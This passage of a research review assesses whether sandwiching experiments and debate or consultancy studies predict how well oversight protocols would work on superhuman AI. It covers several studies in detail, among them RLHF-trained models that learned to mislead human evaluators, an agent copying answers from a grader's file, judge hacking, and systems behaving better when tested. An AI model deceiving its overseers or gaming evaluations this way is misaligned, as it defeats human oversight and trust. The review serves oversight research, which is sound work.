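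Steel's own answer is comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out the stages by which a cause produces its effect in the model. Then they compare the model with the target only at the stages where an important difference is likely. If every difference at earlier stages would show up at a particular later stage, they can examine that stage and skip the earlier ones.

Steel's main example is aflatoxin, which causes cancer in rats but was not found to in mice. People exposed to it have higher rates of cancer, but an experiment to prove it is the cause would be unethical. So researchers compared how the three species process the toxin. The first stage was similar in all three, but at the second, mice detoxified it very effectively, while rats and humans did not. The toxin also caused a characteristic kind of DNA damage in rats, and the same kind appeared in human cells in the laboratory.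 Steel concludes that rats are the better guide to humans.

Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, reply that this does not escape the circle, because the comparison required human data at both stages and, in their view, those data made the rat studies redundant. This seems too strong because, as they note, the study that favoured rats over mice used human blood samples and did not measure clinical outcomes. It could show how human tissue handles the toxin, but not that the toxin causes tumours in a living body. The rat studies provided that evidence, so partial knowledge of the target was useful but not sufficient.

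Howick and colleagues object more convincingly that researchers may not know which stages matter. Doctors once gave certain patients drugs to suppress extra heartbeats, because they thought these beats led to sudden death. Each step of the reasoning was sensible. But in a trial of 1,827 heart attack survivors, 4.5% of those taking either of two such drugs died of heart rhythm problems or cardiac arrest within ten months, compared with 1.2% of those on placebo. The drugs had activated a mechanism that nobody suspected, and comparing the known stages more carefully would not have revealed it.

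Knowledge of mechanisms is more dependable for doubting a prediction than for trusting it. One known difference at an important stage can be enough for doubt, but several known similarities don't rule out an unknown difference elsewhere. For example, the drug benoxaprofen worked in trials with patients aged 18 to 65, then killed some elderly patients in ordinary use. Doctors had grounds to expect trouble because the liver breaks the drug down, and liver function declines in frail old people.

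### What a pass is worth

If most oversight protocols would fail on a superhuman system, most of those that pass a fairly accurate sandwiching test may fail too. In an invented example, developers have 100 protocols, of which 20 would work on a superhuman system. The test passes 90% of the protocols that would work, which is 18. It rejects 70% of the 80 that would fail (its specificity), so the other 24 also pass. Of the 42 protocols that pass, only 18, or 43%, would work.

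If the specificity rises to 95%, only four bad protocols pass, and a protocol that passes has an 82% chance of success. Improving the detection of good protocols helps much less. With specificity at 70%, detecting every good protocol would raise the chance only from 43% to 45%.

The result also depends heavily on how many protocols would have worked in the first place:

| Share of protocols that would work | Chance that a protocol which passes would work, at 70% specificity | The same chance at 95% specificity |
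|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 49% |
| 20% | 43% | 82% |
| 50% | 75% | 95% |

Developers could also require each protocol to pass two tests. If two tests with 70% specificity make their errors independently, a protocol that passes both has a 69% chance of working. If the second test wrongly passes exactly the same protocols as the first, the chance stays at 43%. Ten sandwiching experiments that all use short reading questions may therefore provide less evidence than ten experiments with independent errors.

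Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, studied the same problem in drug discovery with a mathematical model. They treat predictive validity as the correlation between candidate drugs' scores on a laboratory test and how well those drugs would do in patients. A test with a correlation of 1 would rank the drugs correctly, and one with a correlation of 0 would do no better than chance. When good drugs are rare, raising the correlation by 0.1, from 0.5 to 0.6 for example, often improves the choice of drugs more than testing ten times as many. Testing more drugs lets researchers keep only the highest scorers, but this helps little if scores are only weakly correlated with success in patients.

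Scannell and Bosley also compared one good test with several mediocre ones. When a tenth of the candidates were good enough and each test passed the top tenth, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 required 14 candidates for every good one found. Two tests in a row with correlations of 0.7 required 33, and three with correlations of 0.6 required 70. The single test also let through a smaller share of bad candidates. Adding a test can make the selection worse if its results closely match those of the first test but have little relation to results in patients.

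There is some historical support for this. According to Scannell and colleagues, researchers who tested a few hundred compounds on whole animals around 1930 were more productive at finding antibacterial drugs than those who screened about ten million compounds against isolated molecular targets around 2000. Scannell and Bosley suspect that a decline in the quality of models also explains why the cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold after inflation between 1950 and 2010, even as laboratory methods became far more efficient. They suggest that good models are needed less once they have led to good treatments, while poor models stay in use because the disease remains uncured. This is a hypothesis, and they did not measure the decline directly.

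They assume that no more than about 10% of candidates would succeed, so their comparison between a 0.1 increase in correlation and a tenfold increase in testing does not apply directly to the example with 20 good protocols in 100. Their general point does apply, so a developer with a limited budget may do better by making one sandwiching experiment more like the eventual task than by running many more protocols through an existing one.

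### The criteria applied to sandwiching

Sandwiching has good face validity, because its overseers have much the same problem as people supervising a superhuman system. The resemblance is weaker when human debaters replace the AI system, or when the task is a question about a short story instead of a million lines of code. But Sjoberg's warning applies even to a very realistic experiment, because overseers may succeed for reasons that would not hold with a superhuman system.

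Homological validity concerns the choice of participants. If people end up supervising superhuman systems, perhaps with AI assistance, then experiments with human overseers have an advantage over animal research because they study the same species as the target. AI judges are a substitute for human ones, and Carro and colleagues found that debate corrected human judgements but not those of weaker AI models.

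The supervised model in a sandwiching experiment always stands in for a future one. Similar training methods make it plausible that the two will behave alike, much as common ancestry makes it plausible that mice and humans do. Athéa and Heck warn against relying on ancestry alone. Their example is a gene for a protein that is important at the junctions between nerve cells. A single-celled relative of animals has a very similar gene, but its protein is found in the cell nucleus and does an unrelated job.

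Pathogenic validity is a weaker point. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges knew less than the debaters because the researchers had hidden the story from them, and consultants defended wrong answers because the researchers had told them to. A superhuman system's advantage would come from its greater ability, and if it misled people, this would probably be a result of its training. The difference could matter a lot, because a judge who has not read a story can understand the crucial passage as soon as someone quotes it, but a judge who lacks the ability to follow a proof may be no wiser after seeing the crucial line. The 2026 mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues was closer to the superhuman case, because the judge hacking arose during training.

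To assess mechanistic validity, researchers need to know why a protocol worked. If debate helped only because judges saw more of the text, for example, the result would not show that lies are easy to refute. One approach, based on Steel's method, is to divide the process into stages. The system makes a false claim, its opponent finds the flaw and explains it, the judge understands the explanation and changes the verdict, and training then discourages such claims. The stages most likely to change with a superhuman system are finding the flaw and explaining it to someone far less able. Researchers can vary both now by using debaters of different strengths and judges with different levels of knowledge.

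A system can influence outcomes without persuading the judge. The agent in Thaman's study, for example, copied its answers from the grading program's file. The failure of the heart drugs was similar, because the effect came by a route missing from the researchers' account. A sandwiching experiment cannot reveal such routes if the system can only write messages to a judge.

Predictive validity is the criterion that sandwiching is furthest from meeting. Willner could check the helplessness model's results against drugs known to work and drugs known to fail. No oversight protocol is known to work on a superhuman system, so researchers cannot tell how many good protocols a sandwiching experiment would wrongly reject. They can look for false positives by including protocols that ought to fail, such as one in which overseers approve whatever sounds right. An experiment that passes such a protocol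 is seriously flawed. But an experiment that rejects it gives only weak evidence of high specificity, because the protocols that developers seriously consider will have less obvious faults.

Scannell and colleagues recommend stating a model's domain of validity, the range of conditions in which its predictions should hold. For decades, researchers screened cancer drugs on fast-growing cells. The screens were fairly good at predicting success against cancers that resembled those cells, and the drugs they found worked well in some fast-growing cancers, such as childhood leukaemias, but were of limited use in most others. Sandwiching tasks tend to have answers that experts can score, so the experiments may likewise favour protocols that work well on tasks of that kind. A developer who wants to use the winning protocol to supervise open-ended research would need a separate argument that it works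 there.

### Where the comparison with animals breaks down

Unlike a disease, an AI system can change because it is evaluated. Cancers evolve resistance to drugs, but not because a researcher has measured them. A system trained on an overseer's verdicts changes in response to them and may learn to exploit the overseer's errors. A protocol could therefore pass a test on a system that has never trained under it and fail once the system has trained under it for a long time. A sufficiently capable system might also recognise a test and behave better during it, so even a perfect copy of the real task could give misleading results.

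Steel discusses a related problem in social policy, where an intervention can change the system researchers studied beforehand. Trott recounts one of Steel's examples, an irrigation project that let Malaysian villagers grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first almost everyone benefited. But the second crop required a quick harvest, so landowners began to rent harvesting machines. Poorer villagers lost wages, and wealthier farmers had less reason to secure their labour with feasts and bonuses. Even an accurate study of the village before the project could have led to the wrong forecast. Training against an overseer carries the same risk, and standard animal models offer little guidance on it.

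In another respect, oversight researchers are better placed than drug researchers. Mice do not gradually become more like humans, but developers keep producing more capable AI models. Researchers can use results from one model to predict how a protocol will perform on the next, then test the prediction when that model arrives. Athéa and Heck's objection that predictive validity can be confirmed only afterwards is less damaging when there are many chances to check, each taking months instead of the decade or more that a drug may need. The method still requires tasks with known answers. A run of correct forecasts below expert level would be encouraging, but it would not test whether the protocol still works once experts can no longer follow the model's work.

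The failure rates of animal research don't help much in estimating the odds that an oversight protocol which passes a sandwiching test will work. The 5% approval rate in the data of Ineichen and colleagues doesn't carry over to oversight, because it reflects, among other things, the diseases studied, commercial decisions and the demands of regulators. Success rates also vary widely within medicine. Scannell and colleagues cite an analysis of about 10,000 drugs, grouped by how they work and which disease they treat. Some groups, such as drugs that reduce stomach acid to treat duodenal ulcers, succeeded every time, while others failed every time. Nobody has a comparable set of oversight protocols with known outcomes, so there is no base rate to put in the table above.

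Scannell and colleagues suggest that experts who lack such data should still estimate a test's predictive validity numerically and give a range, such as a correlation of 0.7 with a range of 0.4 to 0.8. They prefer this to a label like "good", which people interpret differently. An estimate of how well sandwiching predicts whether oversight will work on superhuman systems would probably need a range that includes values near zero.

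## Experiments with human overseers

Several hundred people have acted as overseers in experiments, answering exam questions, judging debates or checking programs with varying amounts of help. The results are mixed and depend a lot on how the researchers put the overseers at a disadvantage and what they compared the protocol with.

### The first experiment

Bowman and colleagues mainly wanted to show that sandwiching was feasible, so in 2022 they tested a very simple protocol in which a person chats with the model. The model was a 52-billion-parameter assistant trained with RLHF to be helpful. One task used MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions ranging from high-school to professional level. The other used QuALITY, which consists of multiple-choice questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Such a story usually takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five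 minutes per question, so they needed the model to find the relevant passages.

A data-labelling company recruited ten participants, five for each task. They answered 100 questions with the model's help and a different 100 without it. They could question the model however they liked and reset the conversation to keep it from staying consistent with its earlier answers. Answer keys and published estimates took the place of experts.

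| | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model answering directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined vote of people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (estimated) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

With the model's help, individuals closed 55% of the gap between their unaided score and the expert estimate on MMLU, and 63% on QuALITY. They also beat the model's best result by about ten points on both tasks. Language models have since become far better at such questions, so the scores are out of date, but the design is still worth examining because later experiments had to deal with the same problems.

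The averages leave out one of the five participants on each task. Working alone, one of these people scored 84% on MMLU and the other 89% on QuALITY, well above the model. Bowman and colleagues removed them because overseers in a sandwiching experiment are supposed to know less than the model. The exclusion fits the design, but it makes the protocol look better. With all five participants included, the unaided averages would have been about 63% on MMLU and 57% on QuALITY, and the assisted results might have shown that strong participants gain little. An organisation supervising a superhuman system would presumably choose its most capable people.

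The participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which encouraged them to try different strategies. They don't seem to have learned much about the subject matter, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted session. But with this feedback, they didn't have to do the hardest part of an overseer's job, which is to decide without an answer key whether a method is reliable enough to use.

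Someone who acted only on the participants' most confident answers would have avoided few of the mistakes. Bowman and colleagues combined the participants' answers in a vote weighted by confidence. On MMLU, the vote reached the maximum possible confidence for 84 questions, and 81% of those answers were right, so about 16 of the roughly 22 wrong answers were held with near certainty. On QuALITY, the same was true of about 11 of the 14 errors. In some cases, participants had accepted a false claim because it sounded plausible and they could not check it.

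It is also unclear how much participants actually oversaw the model. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. A second dataset showed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that participants may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. The pattern doesn't prove this, because hard questions may simply have led to longer conversations.

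A rough calculation suggests that participants could have come close to their actual score of 75.4% with such a strategy, without ever catching the model in an error. Suppose that people working alone knew some of the MMLU answers and guessed the rest from four options. Their score of 57.2% then means that they knew about 43% of the answers. If they accepted the model's direct answer to every other question, and it was right 57.2% of the time on those too, they would score 75.6%. These assumptions are generous, because people don't know exactly which answers they know and the model may do worse on questions that people find hard.

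The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72.0%, nearly five points below the actual score. Participants had a better strategy here, because they could ask the model for a quotation and look it up in the story. Recchia and colleagues found no link between accuracy and the number of messages on this task, which also suggests that participants were doing more than simply deferring to the model. The difference matters for transfer, because deferring selectively stops helping once the system knows everything its overseer knows, while checking quotations can still help as long as there is a trustworthy text to check them against.

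### Debates about hidden stories

QuALITY also became the usual test for debate, and the first results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues asked people who knew a text to write one convincing argument for the correct answer and one for a wrong answer. These arguments did not help judges who had not read the whole text. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by the same team, added a round of counter-arguments, but judges again did about equally well with and without the arguments.

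Michael and colleagues made the debates interactive by letting the judge question both debaters and end the debate at any point. Debaters could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges, and 12 of them belonged to New York University's debate team. Any of these features might explain why debate worked here, with judges reaching 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for consultancy.

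The ten-point difference comes from 154 debates and 96 consultancies and is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). The comparison was also not perfectly controlled, because Michael and colleagues added consultancy several months into data collection, by which time the group of debaters had changed somewhat. But debate clearly did better than no help. Nearly all judges started near 50% confidence because they knew nothing about the story, and debaters revealed only 3.5% of its text on average. Michael and colleagues estimated that flaws in some questions limited the highest achievable accuracy to about 92.5%.

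The results with GPT-4 as debater and consultant are harder to interpret. Judges were right 78% of the time after its debates and 80% after its consultancies. Consultancy did well partly because GPT-4 argued unconvincingly for wrong answers, a weakness that more capable systems may not share. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% when it argued for the right one. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer deceived their judges in 40% of cases.

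*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) reported much better results with AI debaters. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without a debate. The team also selected the debaters' arguments for persuasiveness, without using the correct answers. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did, because the consultants' case for wrong answers improved more than their case for right ones.

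Michael and colleagues had predicted this from their judges' errors, so it is encouraging for anyone who hopes the ranking will hold with stronger systems. However, Khan and colleagues studied the effect of persuasiveness mainly with language models as judges, and they describe the result as weak evidence that debate between ideal players would favour the truth. Human debaters and present-day models may also miss dishonest strategies that a better debater would find. Michael and colleagues point out that such strategies are hard to identify from existing debates, because one would have to invent them and then guess whether the judge would fall for them.

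### Missing information and missing ability

In the debates run by Michael and colleagues, judges knew less than the debaters only because they had not seen the story. The questions came from a set that people usually got wrong after 45 seconds with the text, but that everyone got right with unlimited time. The experts were therefore ordinary readers with more time, and a judge could have become one by reading the story for half an hour.

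If a debate went on long enough, the debaters could show the judge the entire story and the gap would disappear. Michael and colleagues deducted points from the judge's score for each extra round to prevent this. More rounds might also help a judge who lacks the ability to follow an argument, but no number of rounds is certain to close a gap in ability.

The genuine quotations also gave the judge facts that neither debater could dispute, and an honest debater could often win by finding the right one. Debaters can quote code just as accurately in a dispute about whether a large program is safe, but the judge needs to know how thousands of lines behave together, and a few quoted lines may not settle that. Most inferences in a debate about a story are of a kind that the judge makes every day, but a more able system could offer a faulty inference that the judge can't tell from a sound one.

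Hiding the text models some superhuman tasks better than others. A system may outperform experts because it has read every paper in a field or every file in a company's archive. Its supervisors might understand any single document but have no time to find the important one. Short debates that bring up the right passage should help with this, and the QuALITY results are relevant evidence. Those results are much weaker evidence for tasks where supervisors could read everything and still not understand it. Michael and colleagues say it is unclear whether their result extends to larger gaps in knowledge or to differences in reasoning and persuasion.

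Time limits, as in Bowman and colleagues' QuALITY task, create the same kind of gap. Exam questions in law or medicine come closer to a gap in ability, because a layperson may not understand the decisive fact even after reading it. But these questions mostly test knowledge a person could acquire with training, and an expert can still write the answer key.

### When the model trains on human approval

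Bowman and colleagues left their model unchanged throughout the experiment, so it could not learn what its overseers would accept. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied models that could. They asked people to evaluate the work of two small language models before and after RLHF. One model answered questions about QuALITY stories, and the other worked on programming problems.

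For the questions, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could read the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run their own tests. As is usual in RLHF, the training relied on automatic substitutes for human ratings. For the questions, these were reward models, which learn to imitate human ratings. One was trained on people's general preferences between chatbot answers, and another on ratings of arguments about these stories. For the programs, the model was rewarded if its code passed two simple tests, because students in a pilot study had mostly used two or three such tests to check programs.

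After training, people approved the models' work more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points, although it was hardly more often correct. The evaluators also made more mistakes:

| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' errors, before → after | Wrong work accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
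| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% on a choice between two answers is worse than guessing at random. The evaluators kept up their effort, using their full three minutes on the questions and spending slightly longer on programs from the trained model. As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Those models improved at the task and misled people far less often.

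Before training, the model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which made its errors easy to spot. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. Its programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on tests, and its faulty programs often passed all of them. One such program passed every test the evaluator had written but only 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the untrained model's attempt at the same problem.

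Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that flaws in the training produced much of this effect. The code cut the stories so short that, by their analysis, the model had enough text to find the right answer in only about one case in eight. The reward models did not see the stories at all. Chandna and colleagues report that the original paper's first author defended withholding the stories by saying that human judges in earlier debates had not seen the full text either.

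When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw reward hacking. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluations. The newer model also showed no reward hacking when they cut the stories again, although it learned little, so the original effect may have depended partly on the older model.

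The criticism is serious, but neither version of the experiment matches the superhuman case. In the original, neither the model nor the reward model had the story, so the model mostly couldn't learn to be right and could earn a higher reward only by learning to persuade. In the corrected version, both had the story. A superhuman system would often know the right answer when its overseer did not, and neither team trained a model under that condition. The programming result is less vulnerable, but the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read.

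### Deference and prior beliefs

In consultancy experiments, the consultant is wrong half of the time, and the judge knows this. Most people who use AI instead get the system's own best answer, which is usually right. Recchia and colleagues designed two studies around this more common situation.

In the first experiment, 192 participants each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. The researchers chose questions so that the model's direct answer was right exactly three times out of four, and told participants that it was right most of the time. Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterward, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting its direct answer. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both options, which did not improve their overall accuracy.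 It did help when the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

The second study gave people much more opportunity to check. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers saw an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research. Freelancers with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. The list may have been poor, since experts thought only about 40% of its questions would lead a layperson in a useful direction.

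More worryingly, the research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. If an answer contains several true statements and a false conclusion, a person who confirms the true statements may come to trust the conclusion as well. Some participants could earn $15 for every correct answer, so a lack of motivation is not an obvious explanation.

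Ten more people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They were right 73% of the time on average, the same as those who had the answer and the list, and two of them outscored all 106 participants in the main study. Ten people are too few to show that the AI's answer did harm, but the result makes it doubtful that the other participants gained much from having both an AI answer and 20 minutes to check it.

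A judge's beliefs about the subject can matter as much as their beliefs about the AI. The judges in the story debates probably had no strong opinions about the unfamiliar stories. To study judges who did have strong opinions, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people who accepted mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of them. The participants judged whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. They gave their judgments before and after a debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, which had access to relevant sources.

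Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, across 448 consultancies. Among people with mainstream views, accuracy was 71.1% after debate and 55.9% after consultancy. Among sceptics, the figures were 69.0% and 64.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2). The experiment therefore supports debate over consultancy for people with mainstream views, but it is unclear whether debate works better for sceptics.

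About half of debate's advantage among mainstream participants came from the harm consultancy did. When these participants began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, they switched about 60% of the time. In a debate, an opponent defended the right answer. Rahman and colleagues found that mainstream participants went from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. Debate also corrected human judgements in Carro and colleagues' 2026 comparison of human and AI judges.

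### Overseers who cannot say what they want

In all these experiments the overseers knew they were looking for the correct answer, but in the website study by Zhou and colleagues, users cannot fully describe what they want. The system therefore breaks the request into a tree of small decisions and asks about them one at a time. The user picks or ranks options, or replies that they don't know or don't care, and the system revises the remaining questions accordingly. The score is the share of the user's requirements that the final document meets.

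The paper's main result is that Gemini 2.5 Pro's score improved by 54% over ordinary conversation, from 0.359 to 0.554. The gains with the other two models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were 33% and 9%. Gemini scored 0.464 when it wrote the document with no conversation, which was better than its score after ordinary conversation. The improvement over 0.464 was 19%.

The language model that played the user in these tests was given the full list of requirements. In a check on 272 questions, it gave the same answer as human annotators 68% of the time, while the annotators agreed with one another 72% of the time. The model matched people reasonably well on single answers, but the check does not show that people would stay patient and consistent through a long series of questions.

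The test with a real user involved one non-expert and ten cases. The documents improved as the conversation went on, but Zhou and colleagues did not compare them with documents from another method. Almost any procedure that gathers more information about what somebody wants should produce this improvement. The idea is promising because even a superhuman system would have to find out what people want, and making small choices is easier than writing a full specification. But a system that picks the questions and the options can also steer the answers, which nobody in the experiment was trying to do. Zhou and colleagues also warn that early misunderstandings may build up.

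### Which predictions the results support

Human experiments do not give a usable estimate of how reliable a protocol would be with a superhuman system. Accuracy after debates with AI debaters ranged from 70% on claims about COVID-19 to 88% on short stories, and no one has shown which features of a task account for the difference. A developer can't solve the problem by keeping only the judgements that people feel sure about. In the human debates of Michael and colleagues, judges who were at least 95% confident were right 88% of the time, only four points more often than judges overall. The judges in the COVID-19 study were overconfident too, especially above 80% confidence.

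The evidence on how oversight methods rank is better. Debate beat consultancy with human debaters, and again with AI debaters on a different subject. The exceptions have plausible explanations, such as GPT-4 being bad at lying. These experiments support using two advocates rather than one that might be lying.

Developers, however, usually have to choose between accepting the answer of a system that is mostly right and using a protocol that might catch its errors. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges in which a protocol had beaten a modern frontier model that simply argues for its preferred answer. Beating such a model also gets harder as systems improve. If a system is right 95% of the time, judges who are right 88% of the time will make its answers worse if they have the final say. A protocol could still be valuable if it caught a few very harmful errors, so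 researchers need to report accuracy separately for cases where the system is wrong. Participants did better in those cases when they read both arguments, which is promising, but the result needs a test planned in advance.

Human experiments are most informative about how oversight fails. In different settings, overseers accepted claims they could not check, missed evidence a consultant withheld, and treated partial confirmation as proof. A more capable system would probably make each of these errors more likely, because it could make more claims the overseer cannot check and select evidence more skilfully.

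Some of the ways overseers succeeded also look fragile. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, participants reached the right answer in 72 conversations where the model's direct answer had been wrong. In 20 of these, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants drew out contradictions, pieced together the model's answers to different questions, or did both. But in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, training made the model's arguments more consistent without making them correct more often, so overseers who rely on catching contradictions should expect to catch fewer of them.

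The experiments offer much less evidence about failures that develop during long training against an overseer. Only Wen and colleagues trained a model with RLHF and then measured how well people could judge its work, and even they used automatic ratings during training because human ratings would have been too expensive. Training a system directly on an overseer's verdicts takes far more judgements than researchers can afford to buy from people, so they often use weaker AI models as judges.

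## Experiments with weaker AI models as overseers

In artificial sandwiching, a weaker AI model plays the overseer, mainly because models are cheaper and faster than people. An answer key usually replaces the experts too, so the whole experiment can run without people. In their 2026 comparison of human and AI judges, Carro and colleagues analysed 507 judgements by people and more than 75,000 by language models. For the human judgements, they recruited about 690 participants, paid them roughly £10 to £20 an hour, and discarded the responses of people who rushed or failed an attention check. The models needed no recruiting, and the researchers could show them every debate twice, swapping the order of the two sides.

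### What the substitution assumes

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used AI judges to compare oversight protocols on nine tasks, with about five million model outputs. Such results are relevant to human oversight only if a weak model relates to a strong one roughly as a person would to a superhuman system.

A small and a large version of the same assistant may differ only in ability. The small model then does best by handing the task to the large one and accepting its answer, so an experiment that scores accuracy rewards it for not overseeing. Researchers usually avoid this by creating a conflict between the models, most simply by telling the large model to argue for a wrong answer. This suits debate and consultancy but is harder to arrange for protocols without an adversary. A model that lies on instruction may also lie differently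 from one that learned to mislead during training.

Weak models also have peculiarities that may affect the results. In the 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues suspect that language models are trained far more on answering questions than on judging debates, so a protocol may score badly because the judge has had little training in judging. The judge and debater also often come from the same developer and are trained on similar data, which could give them shared blind spots that a person would not have.

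In a post about their 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues do not treat the AI judge as a stand-in for a human, because they expect developers to use current AI systems as judges when training the next generation. A single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (word fragments), which people cannot read quickly enough to supply rewards. People would instead write the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the protocol. If development goes this way, experiments with AI judges have better homological validity than experiments with human judges, because they test the kind of overseer that developers will use. The auditors would still face the original problem whenever they could not tell a good result from a bad one.

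### When a critic helps a weaker judge

In the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, debate beat consultancy, a deliberately weak baseline, on every task. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate did better on tasks where the debaters could see an article and the judge could not, but had a small advantage or none where everyone had the same information.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) made a fairer comparison by letting judges see everything the debaters saw and not requiring any model to defend an answer it disbelieved. A proposer wrote its own solution to a programming problem or an abstract grid puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer argued for its solution without a critic.

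They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right solutions with how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that accepts everything therefore scores badly, even if most solutions are right. The last column of the table gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the solution itself:

| Debater / judge | Task | Solved alone, debater / judge | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked the solution, without → with a critic |
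|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 74% / 65% | +7 to +14 points, depending on the prompt | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% / 13% | +14 points | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% / 29% | +16 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 68% / 59% | +1 point (could be chance) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programs | 65% / 52% | 0 points | 67% → 53% |

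Where debate helped, the share of solutions that judges wrongly accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected correct solutions about as often as before. Reducing wrongful acceptances is more useful for training than reducing wrongful rejections, because a model rewarded for bad work learns to produce more of it.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong, and the judge checks the critique instead of summarising it. In the last two pairs in the table, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked far less once it had a critique to repeat. In all five pairs, the strong model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so this advantage alone is not enough for debate to help.

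They call this a hypothesis because five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The pairs that benefited also contained the most capable models, so general ability might explain the pattern equally well. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal), an updated summary that adds mathematics, describes the condition as a minimum level of capability in the judge.

If the hypothesis is right, superhuman systems should easily meet its condition for the critic, since they would presumably find more errors than any person. Whether the judge could meet its condition is more doubtful. Gemini 3 Flash, as the judge, could solve only one puzzle in eight, but it could still use a critique of someone else's solution. The critic could point to one grid that the proposed rule got wrong, and the judge could check that grid. Some superhuman tasks will have errors that can't be reduced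 to such an easy check. Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring whether the critic beats the judge before using debate, but developers could do this only on tasks where somebody already knows the true answers.

Removing the later rounds of argument made almost no difference. With the critic's opening statement alone, judges in the pairs that benefited gave the same verdict as with all the rounds in 94% to 99% of cases. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) gave an earlier hint of this. Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters to win arguments about short stories. Judges were 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters, and gained nothing when consultants received the same training. But they did nearly as well with two consultants who argued for opposite answers and never saw each other's arguments as they did with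 debaters. Much of debate's benefit may therefore come from hearing a second source, whereas the theoretical case for debate depends on opponents refuting each other's lies.

### People and AI models judging the same debates

Carro and colleagues gave human and AI judges debates from the same collection, which allows a more direct check on whether one can replace the other. The debates covered ten developments in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. For each development, the researchers wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. In one pair, the first statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the second was that it only funded research and then gave up on the idea. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements over three rounds. Each participant picked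 a statement from a pair, read one debate about that pair and picked again.

Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate (p = .028). After consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. The percentages that Carro and colleagues report also show how many judges changed their minds in each direction:

| Judge and protocol | Accuracy, before → after | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
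|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% → 57.6% | 4 of 38 | 19 of 54 |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% → 48.8% | 18 of 41 | 16 of 39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% → 78.9% | 17 of 162 | 5 of 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 84.4% → 76.6% | 22 of 162 | 7 of 30 |

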